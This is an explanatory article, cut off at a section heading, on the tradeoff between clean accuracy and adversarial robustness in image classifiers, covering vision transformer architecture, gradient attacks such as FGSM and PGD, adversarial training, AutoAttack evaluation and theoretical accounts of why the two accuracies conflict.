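# Natural accuracy and adversarial robustness in vision transformers, and adapters that set the balance between them

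## Vision transformers, adversarial attacks and the two accuracies

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures by adjusting millions of numbers called parameters. Researchers have known for more than a decade that someone with access to a network can make it mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, by changing every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label despite such changes. The standard way to achieve it is to train the network on altered pictures, but this usually causes more mistakes on unaltered ones.

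Vision transformers, a family of classifiers that dates from 2020, follow the same pattern. Developers usually start with a vision transformer that someone else has trained on a very large collection of pictures. Some researchers add small trainable modules, called adapters, to such a network to set the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

### One picture through a vision transformer

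Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network built for machine translation, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts each image into squares and processes them as if they were words. A common version is ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the Base size and 16 is the side of a square in pixels.

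Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture is a list of 150,528 numbers. Cutting it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers of each patch into a vector, or token, which in this model also has 768 entries. The network puts one more vector in front of the 196, the class token. At this point the class token holds nothing about the photograph; it is the same learned vector for every picture. Finally the network adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from.

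The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that works on each token separately and widens it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

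MSA is multi-head self-attention and LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard range. Because of the terms after the plus signs, each part adds a correction to the tokens instead of replacing them.

Self-attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

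$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every token receives a weighted average of all the values. The divisor keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, since a dot product of two random vectors of length $d_k$ has a variance of $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish and stall learning. Each block of ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has $d_k = 64$ and its own 197 by 197 table of weights. One row of that table holds the class token's weights on the patches, and plotting that row over the photograph gives the simplest kind of attention map.

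After the twelfth block, the network keeps only the class token. A linear layer, the classification head, maps the token's 768 numbers to 1,000 scores (logits), one for each category in the standard ImageNet dataset, and the category with the highest score is the prediction. The patches can therefore affect the prediction only through their effect on the class token in the preceding blocks.

The whole model has 86 million parameters. Each block has about 7 million, two thirds of them in the MLP. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when such networks were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, without strong regularization, they were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size (the older design, which slides small filters across the picture). With 14 to 300 million pictures, the gap closed or reversed. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*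 (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 83.97% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 14 million pictures. Few groups can repeat that pretraining, which is a good reason to use an already trained network as the backbone and add to it.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

Let $x$ be a picture that the network classifies correctly as $y$, and let $g_k(x)$ be the score for class $k$. An adversarial example is another picture $z$ such that

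$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The L-infinity norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter all 150,528 values at once, but none by more than the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$.

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 before the network receives it. A radius of 1/255 therefore allows a change of one brightness level. At 4/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 116 to 124. At 8/255, it can change to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction.

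*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. In a simple example, one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who raises each value by 4/255 where the weight is positive, and lowers it by the same amount where the weight is negative, moves the sum by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 24. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about 0.06, because the changes mostly cancel. The weights here are invented, but the ratio between the two effects, about 388, is the square root of the number of values. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

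Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does exactly this in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the right label less probability. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to reduce the loss, whereas FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to increase it.

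A gradient is only accurate close to the point where one computes it, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Take a radius of 4/255, steps of 1/255 and five steps, which makes the attack PGD-5. If the gradient points upward every time, a value of 120 goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and the fifth step, which would reach 125, ends at 124 again. If the sign flips at the third step only, the value goes 121, 122, 121, 122, 123. FGSM has no way to make that correction.

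Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Training on attacked pictures

The same authors stated adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

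The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces. In practice, the training program attacks each batch with PGD, updates the parameters on the result, and then attacks the updated network with the next batch. An older method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, weighted the losses on clean and FGSM pictures equally. On handwritten digits, it cut one network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

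Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network, to compute the loss for the current version of the picture, and a backward pass, to carry the gradient from the loss to the pixels. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the last. With $K$ steps and one more pair of passes for the parameter update, an iteration takes $K+1$ times as much computation as in ordinary training, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). The true factor is somewhat lower, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) equates an iteration with ten attack steps to about 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary iteration,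 which makes the factor about nine. The finished network needs no extra computation to run.

### Measuring the two accuracies

Clean accuracy, also called natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. An image that the network gets wrong without an attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 30 robust ImageNet models average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255.

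Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but robust accuracy depends on whether the network withstands every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this cannot be determined exactly for networks of realistic size. One successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make the network look much more robust than it is.

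Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, retested 49 published models and showed how inflated reported robustness could be. They traced many of the inflated figures to PGD itself. PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, also shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain of the right label, and at some point the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though there may be many adversarial examples nearby. This is a case of gradient masking, where a network appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack. On CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes), one defended network had an accuracy of 89.48% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but zero under an attack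 on a different loss.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not change when all the scores grow or shrink together;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

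AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It has no settings to tune, so the developers of a defence cannot choose weak ones, accidentally or deliberately. In 48 of the 49 cases, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. For the one ImageNet model tested at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from the reported 33.38% to 27.6%.

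RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and fixed the radii at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, and in 2026 Bunzel still describes the attack as widely accepted. Croce and Hein, however, offered it only as the minimum test that any new defence should pass. RobustBench also excludes networks with random components, with gradients that are zero by design, or with an optimization loop inside them, because a standard test can fail on these and each case needs its own attack. Croce and Hein attacked only 1,000 ImageNet pictures per model, as did Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, and at that sample size a figure near 50% has a sampling error of about three points either way.

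With two accuracies there is often no single best model. Here are four invented ones:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1% |
| B | 78% | 40% |
| C | 72% | 48% |
| D | 75% | 37% |

Model B beats D on both accuracies, so B dominates D and there is no reason to use D. No model dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto frontier. The choice among them depends on how much the user fears an attack. A method that lets the user switch between A, B and C moves along the frontier, whereas a new model with 80% natural and 44% robust accuracy would push it outward. The frontier also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure robustness. If the developers of D had used a weak attack and reported 43% robust accuracy, D would have appeared to be on the frontier.

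### Other test sets

Robust accuracy covers tiny changes chosen by an adversary. Several variants of ImageNet test for trouble that arises without one:

- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs that its makers kept because they fool a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
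- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five severities, and its score, the mean corruption error, is the model's error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, averaged over the 15 kinds, so lower is better.
- Conflict stimuli, which Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced, combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant.

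Shape bias, the usual score for conflict stimuli, is the share of answers that name the shape, out of all answers that name either the shape or the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture often fills much more of the picture than the shape does, so a network may answer "elephant" only because the elephant texture covers a larger area.

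## Why accuracy and robustness pull apart

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls. Some argue that the tradeoff is inherent in the data, because many of the patterns that predict a label are fragile. Others argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but that developers lack the data or training methods to find it.

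### An artificial task where no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a classification task simple enough for a proof. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers that take the place of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

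With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the input's first number, the strong feature, agrees with the label 95% of the time. The other 10,000 numbers are weak features. Each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, so its sign gives the right label only 51.2% of the time.

Averaging the weak features gives an accurate predictor of the class. The average still has a mean of 0.03 in the positive class, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

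Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

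A cleverer combination does not escape the problem. The best possible clean classifier, which weights all 10,001 numbers by how much they reveal about the label, reaches about 99.95%, and its robust accuracy is below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit: if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a radius of at least $2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% ($\delta = 0.01$) therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and one of 96% caps it at 76%. At 95% the cap is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

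The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while their weak features point to −1. Without an attack, 5% of the negative class looks like this, because the strong feature happens to be wrong. Under attack, 95% of the positive class looks like this, because the attacker has reversed the weak features. The two groups follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that answers +1 gets the attacked positive examples right and the clean negative ones wrong. Each percentage point of clean error in one class therefore adds at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy in the other. The argument doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so more data would not help.

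Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a simple linear classifier on this task when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta$ of at least 0.04 here). Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to $p$, at any perturbation radius below 1, because the classifier stops using the weak features, even though together they carry more information than the strong one.

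In this model, the robust feature is by far the best single predictor, with 95% accuracy against 51.2% for a weak feature, so it is misleading to call robust features "robust non-predictive", as some descriptions do. However, a classifier that relies on the robust feature alone can never exceed 95%, whereas the weak features have no such limit when there are enough of them. The difference between the two accuracies can also be much smaller than in the example above. In a variant of the model from *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020), the best clean classifier reaches 94.4%, and a robust one reaches 88.0% both with and without an attack.

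*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes a related effect for a given perturbation rather than the worst one. If the perturbation changes more than half of a model's answers, a higher clean accuracy means a lower accuracy afterwards. Suppose it flips 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones in a two-class task. A model with 90% clean accuracy then ends at 18%, but one with 99% ends at about 11%, because more of its answers were right before the flip.

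### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

The weak features in the Tsipras model are an invention. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for their equivalent in real pictures. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

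$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is a robust feature if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. In the example above, the strong feature's correlation with the label falls from 0.9 to 0.84 under attack. Each weak feature's correlation goes from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is now weakly correlated with the wrong label.

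Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. Their first experiment removed non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps, until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the new picture the original's label. Because the starting picture was unrelated to that label, only features that the robust network uses should predict it. They then trained a new network on these pictures without any attacks and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

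| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The radii here are measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so they are not comparable with the fractions of 255 used for L-infinity attacks. A change with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 2.3/255.

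The third row is the most important because ordinary training produced a fairly robust network there merely by using different pictures. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. The network is still much less robust than the one that supplied the features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the altered pictures not closely resembling the test pictures.

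Their second experiment kept only the non-robust features. They perturbed each training picture, within an L2 radius of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

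In a harder version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, were labeled as the same other class. A network that learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would then mislabel every normal dog, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones such as "dog" and "bird", accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of the new class. This would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns.

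Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh, who found that robust features can account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. Non-robust features are also only one cause of vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful about normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

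Robust features can also come from the background rather than the object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained networks and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. They explain this with a linear model in which the attacker's changes have a limited total size. An L2 attacker can concentrate these changes on the object if the classifier uses only the object, but must divide them if the classifier also uses the background. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the maximum amount at once, so the effect appears only when the background features are larger in scale than those of the object. In their experiments, the effect was weaker for L-infinity training.

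Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that networks use non-robust features and that these features work on new pictures, but not that high accuracy requires them. They describe an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

### TRADES: two kinds of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approached the conflict by dividing up the errors. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and a picture can count towards it in only two ways. Either the network already mislabels the unaltered picture, which is a natural error, or it labels the picture correctly but an allowed perturbation can push it across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Zhang and colleagues call the second case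 a boundary error. No picture can belong to both groups, so

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%. Its natural error was therefore 15.08% and its robust error was 43.39%. The difference, 28.31%, was its boundary error.

The equation by itself allows a better classifier to reduce both kinds of error, but Zhang and colleagues give an example where this is impossible. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a strip with the other label. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because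 no attack can change its output.

Their training method, TRADES, minimizes a smooth substitute for each of the two errors, because a simple count of mistakes has no useful gradient:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'} L(f(X), f(X'))\Big].$$

The first term compares the network's output on the clean picture $X$ with the true label $Y$, as in ordinary training. The second compares its output on the clean picture with its output on an attacked version $X'$, without using the true label, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only the attacked picture and the true label, so it has no setting for the balance between the two errors. PGD finds $X'$ as usual, except that it must start from a slightly shifted picture, because at $X$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

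Since $\lambda$ divides the second term, a larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness (in some later methods, a larger $\lambda$ does). Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a radius of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. The two error columns are calculated from their accuracies.

| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
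|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

Further down the table, each point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Between the first two rows, robust accuracy rises by 18 points while clean accuracy falls by 4. Between the last two, robust accuracy rises by only 6 points while clean accuracy falls by 5. The loss also depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same change in $1/\lambda$ reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, from 99.41% to 99.16%, and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

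### Could one classifier have both?

In the Tsipras model and in the alternating strips, the attacker can turn an example of one class into a perfectly normal example of the other. It is not obvious that this is possible with photographs. The conflict observed there could have three different sources:

- It could be inherent in the data, so that no classifier has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however many pictures there are to learn from.
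- It could come from finite samples: a classifier with both properties exists, but finding it takes more examples than finding one that is merely accurate.
- It could come from present training methods, which miss such a classifier even when the data would be sufficient.

The simplest argument against an inherent conflict is that people are both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person gives the same answer before and after the attack. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and responded that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. The human example shows that good accuracy and robustness can coexist,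 but it may not show that a classifier can gain the last few points of benchmark accuracy without non-robust features.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, make a more formal argument by measuring the L-infinity distance between pictures with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance is 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels, while the usual attack changes a pixel value by at most 8 levels. In Restricted ImageNet, the smallest distance is 0.180, or about 46 levels, after a few duplicates and very noisy pictures are removed. In all four datasets they examined, training pictures with different labels were more than twice the usual attack radius apart, as were test pictures and training pictures of other classes.

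They then proved that such a separation is enough. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all its possible pictures, and compute

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big).$$

The classifier chooses the class with the smallest value. A clean picture has a distance of zero from its own class, so the classifier labels it correctly. If an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, the picture is at most 8 levels from its own class. If the measured separation holds for all possible pictures, it is also at least 54 − 8 = 46 levels from every other class. The answer then stays the same, and both accuracies are 100%. The function $f$ is also locally Lipschitz, meaning its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the picture changes. Yang and colleagues conclude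 that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. They note that the Tsipras model violates their condition, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the two classes overlap.

The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. The proof's classifier depends on every possible picture of each class, and Yang and colleagues could measure only the pictures in the datasets. Samples can be far apart even when the underlying classes overlap, as they do in the Tsipras model. In 50,000 draws from the version with 10,000 weak features, the smallest L-infinity distance between two examples of different classes would almost certainly be more than 4, over 60 times the radius of 0.06. L-infinity distance is the largest of the 10,001 feature differences, and with so many noisy features, at least one difference is almost certain to be large. These samples would easily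 pass the separation test, yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs with different labels, if any exist, must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so an accurate and robust classifier for those test sets should exist. This is true, but a classifier could be accurate and robust there by memorizing the test pictures, which would not help with new ones. Their work refutes the view that the usual datasets contain nearly identical pictures with different labels, but it does not show whether a network can learn both properties from a realistic training set.

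### The part played by limited data

In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, both networks classified every clean training picture correctly, and the adversarially trained one also withstood the attack on all of them. That network evidently had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the pictures it had seen. The difference in accuracy appeared only on new pictures, which led Raghunathan and colleagues to suspect a shortage of data.

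Their 2020 paper shows how extra training data can increase a model's error even when every label is correct. Suppose that the true rule is $y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, and that the original training data give no information about either weight. A method that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data will estimate both as 0. Adding one correct example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 1$, requires the weights to add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate of $\theta_1$ has improved, but that of $\theta_2$ is now wrong, which matters more if $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$ in the test data. If both have a mean of 0, and $x_2$ has a variance of 10 and $x_1$ a variance of 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A second extra example that determined both weights would remove the error. Adversarial training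 also adds correct examples near the training pictures, and with too few pictures it can likewise distort the model's predictions elsewhere.

The evidence from real images is mixed. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on parts of CIFAR-10, the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They extrapolated, but did not observe, that it would disappear with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, in which adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and hurt it as the number grew. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different starting point for training, which made their optimization work better. Still, their prediction about unlimited data is hard to rely on while the two groups disagree about the direction of the trend.

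Better evidence comes from robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels many unlabelled pictures, and the robust network then includes them, with those labels, in its training data, which keeps its predictions close to the ordinary network's. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this eliminates the loss of clean accuracy in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of the labelled training set, and helped most when that set was small. A shortage of data therefore explains at least part of the loss. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

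### The part played by training methods

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the tradeoff in the training methods. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the clean training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test pictures. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorizing the data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both accuracies rose, the original network was not on the Pareto frontier, and part of its lost accuracy was avoidable.

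The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Dropout raised the most robust TRADES network from 84.46% to 84.69% clean accuracy and from 48.58% to 52.32% robust accuracy. Ordinary training with dropout reached 93.87% clean accuracy, still about nine points higher. A better method might close this gap, but Yang and colleagues did not have one. Their results also do not show whether the gap comes from bad methods or scarce data, since both commonly produce a large difference between training and test accuracy.

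Non-robust features may explain why robust training lacks enough data. Ilyas and colleagues note that robust training discards these features, which leaves less usable information in each image. It should therefore need more images to reach the same accuracy, even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.

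## How the conflict shows up in vision transformers

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained two ViT-B/16 models from scratch on ImageNet, one normally and one adversarially, as baselines for their own method. Their architecture differs from the standard one only in that the classification head takes the average of the final patch tokens instead of the class token. They used PGD with two steps at a radius of 4/255 for adversarial training, and with 40 steps at the same radius for testing.

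| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 82.64% | 76.88% |
| ImageNet, PGD-40 at 4/255 | 0% | 56.19% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 28.03% | 12.35% |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 64.45% | 55.44% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 47.94% | 55.76% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 34.43% | 40.11% |
| Conflict stimuli (shape against texture) | 30.47% | 59.45% |

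All the figures are accuracies, including those for ImageNet-C, so higher is better. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.76 points, so the network made a third more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Of every 100 pictures, it mislabelled about 23 without any attack and another 21 under PGD, and it still labelled 56 correctly under that attack. A stronger mixture of attacks, AutoAttack plus a method that targets many wrong classes in turn, lowered robust accuracy to 54.15%.

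On the other test sets, the robust network did much worse on difficult photographs and on corrupted ones, but better on drawings and renditions, and it was right almost twice as often on the conflict stimuli. This fits the idea that adversarial training discards fine surface patterns, which help with photographs and are mostly missing from drawings. Across eight test sets, including ImageNet, the two networks have nearly equal average accuracy, at 55.84% and 56.09%.

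A different training recipe can change these numbers substantially. RobustBench's model list on PyPI includes an adversarially trained ViT-B from 2022 with 68.38% clean and 34.40% robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists another ViT-B/16 with 74.7% and 49.7%. The network of Rebuffi and colleagues has higher clean and robust accuracy than either. The test images and attacks differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain 20 points of robust accuracy. A single robust transformer with disappointing clean accuracy may therefore be badly trained, so its shortfall is a poor measure of how much clean accuracy must be lost to gain robustness.

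Data augmentation, the random cropping, recolouring and mixing of training pictures, is one possible explanation for the difference. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues recommended weak augmentation for robust transformers and reached 47.60% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues used heavy augmentation, beat that record by 6.55 points, and concluded that large models still benefit from it. However, Debenedetti's network was an XCiT, a transformer with some convolutions and a different form of attention, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

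### The early claim that transformers are more robust

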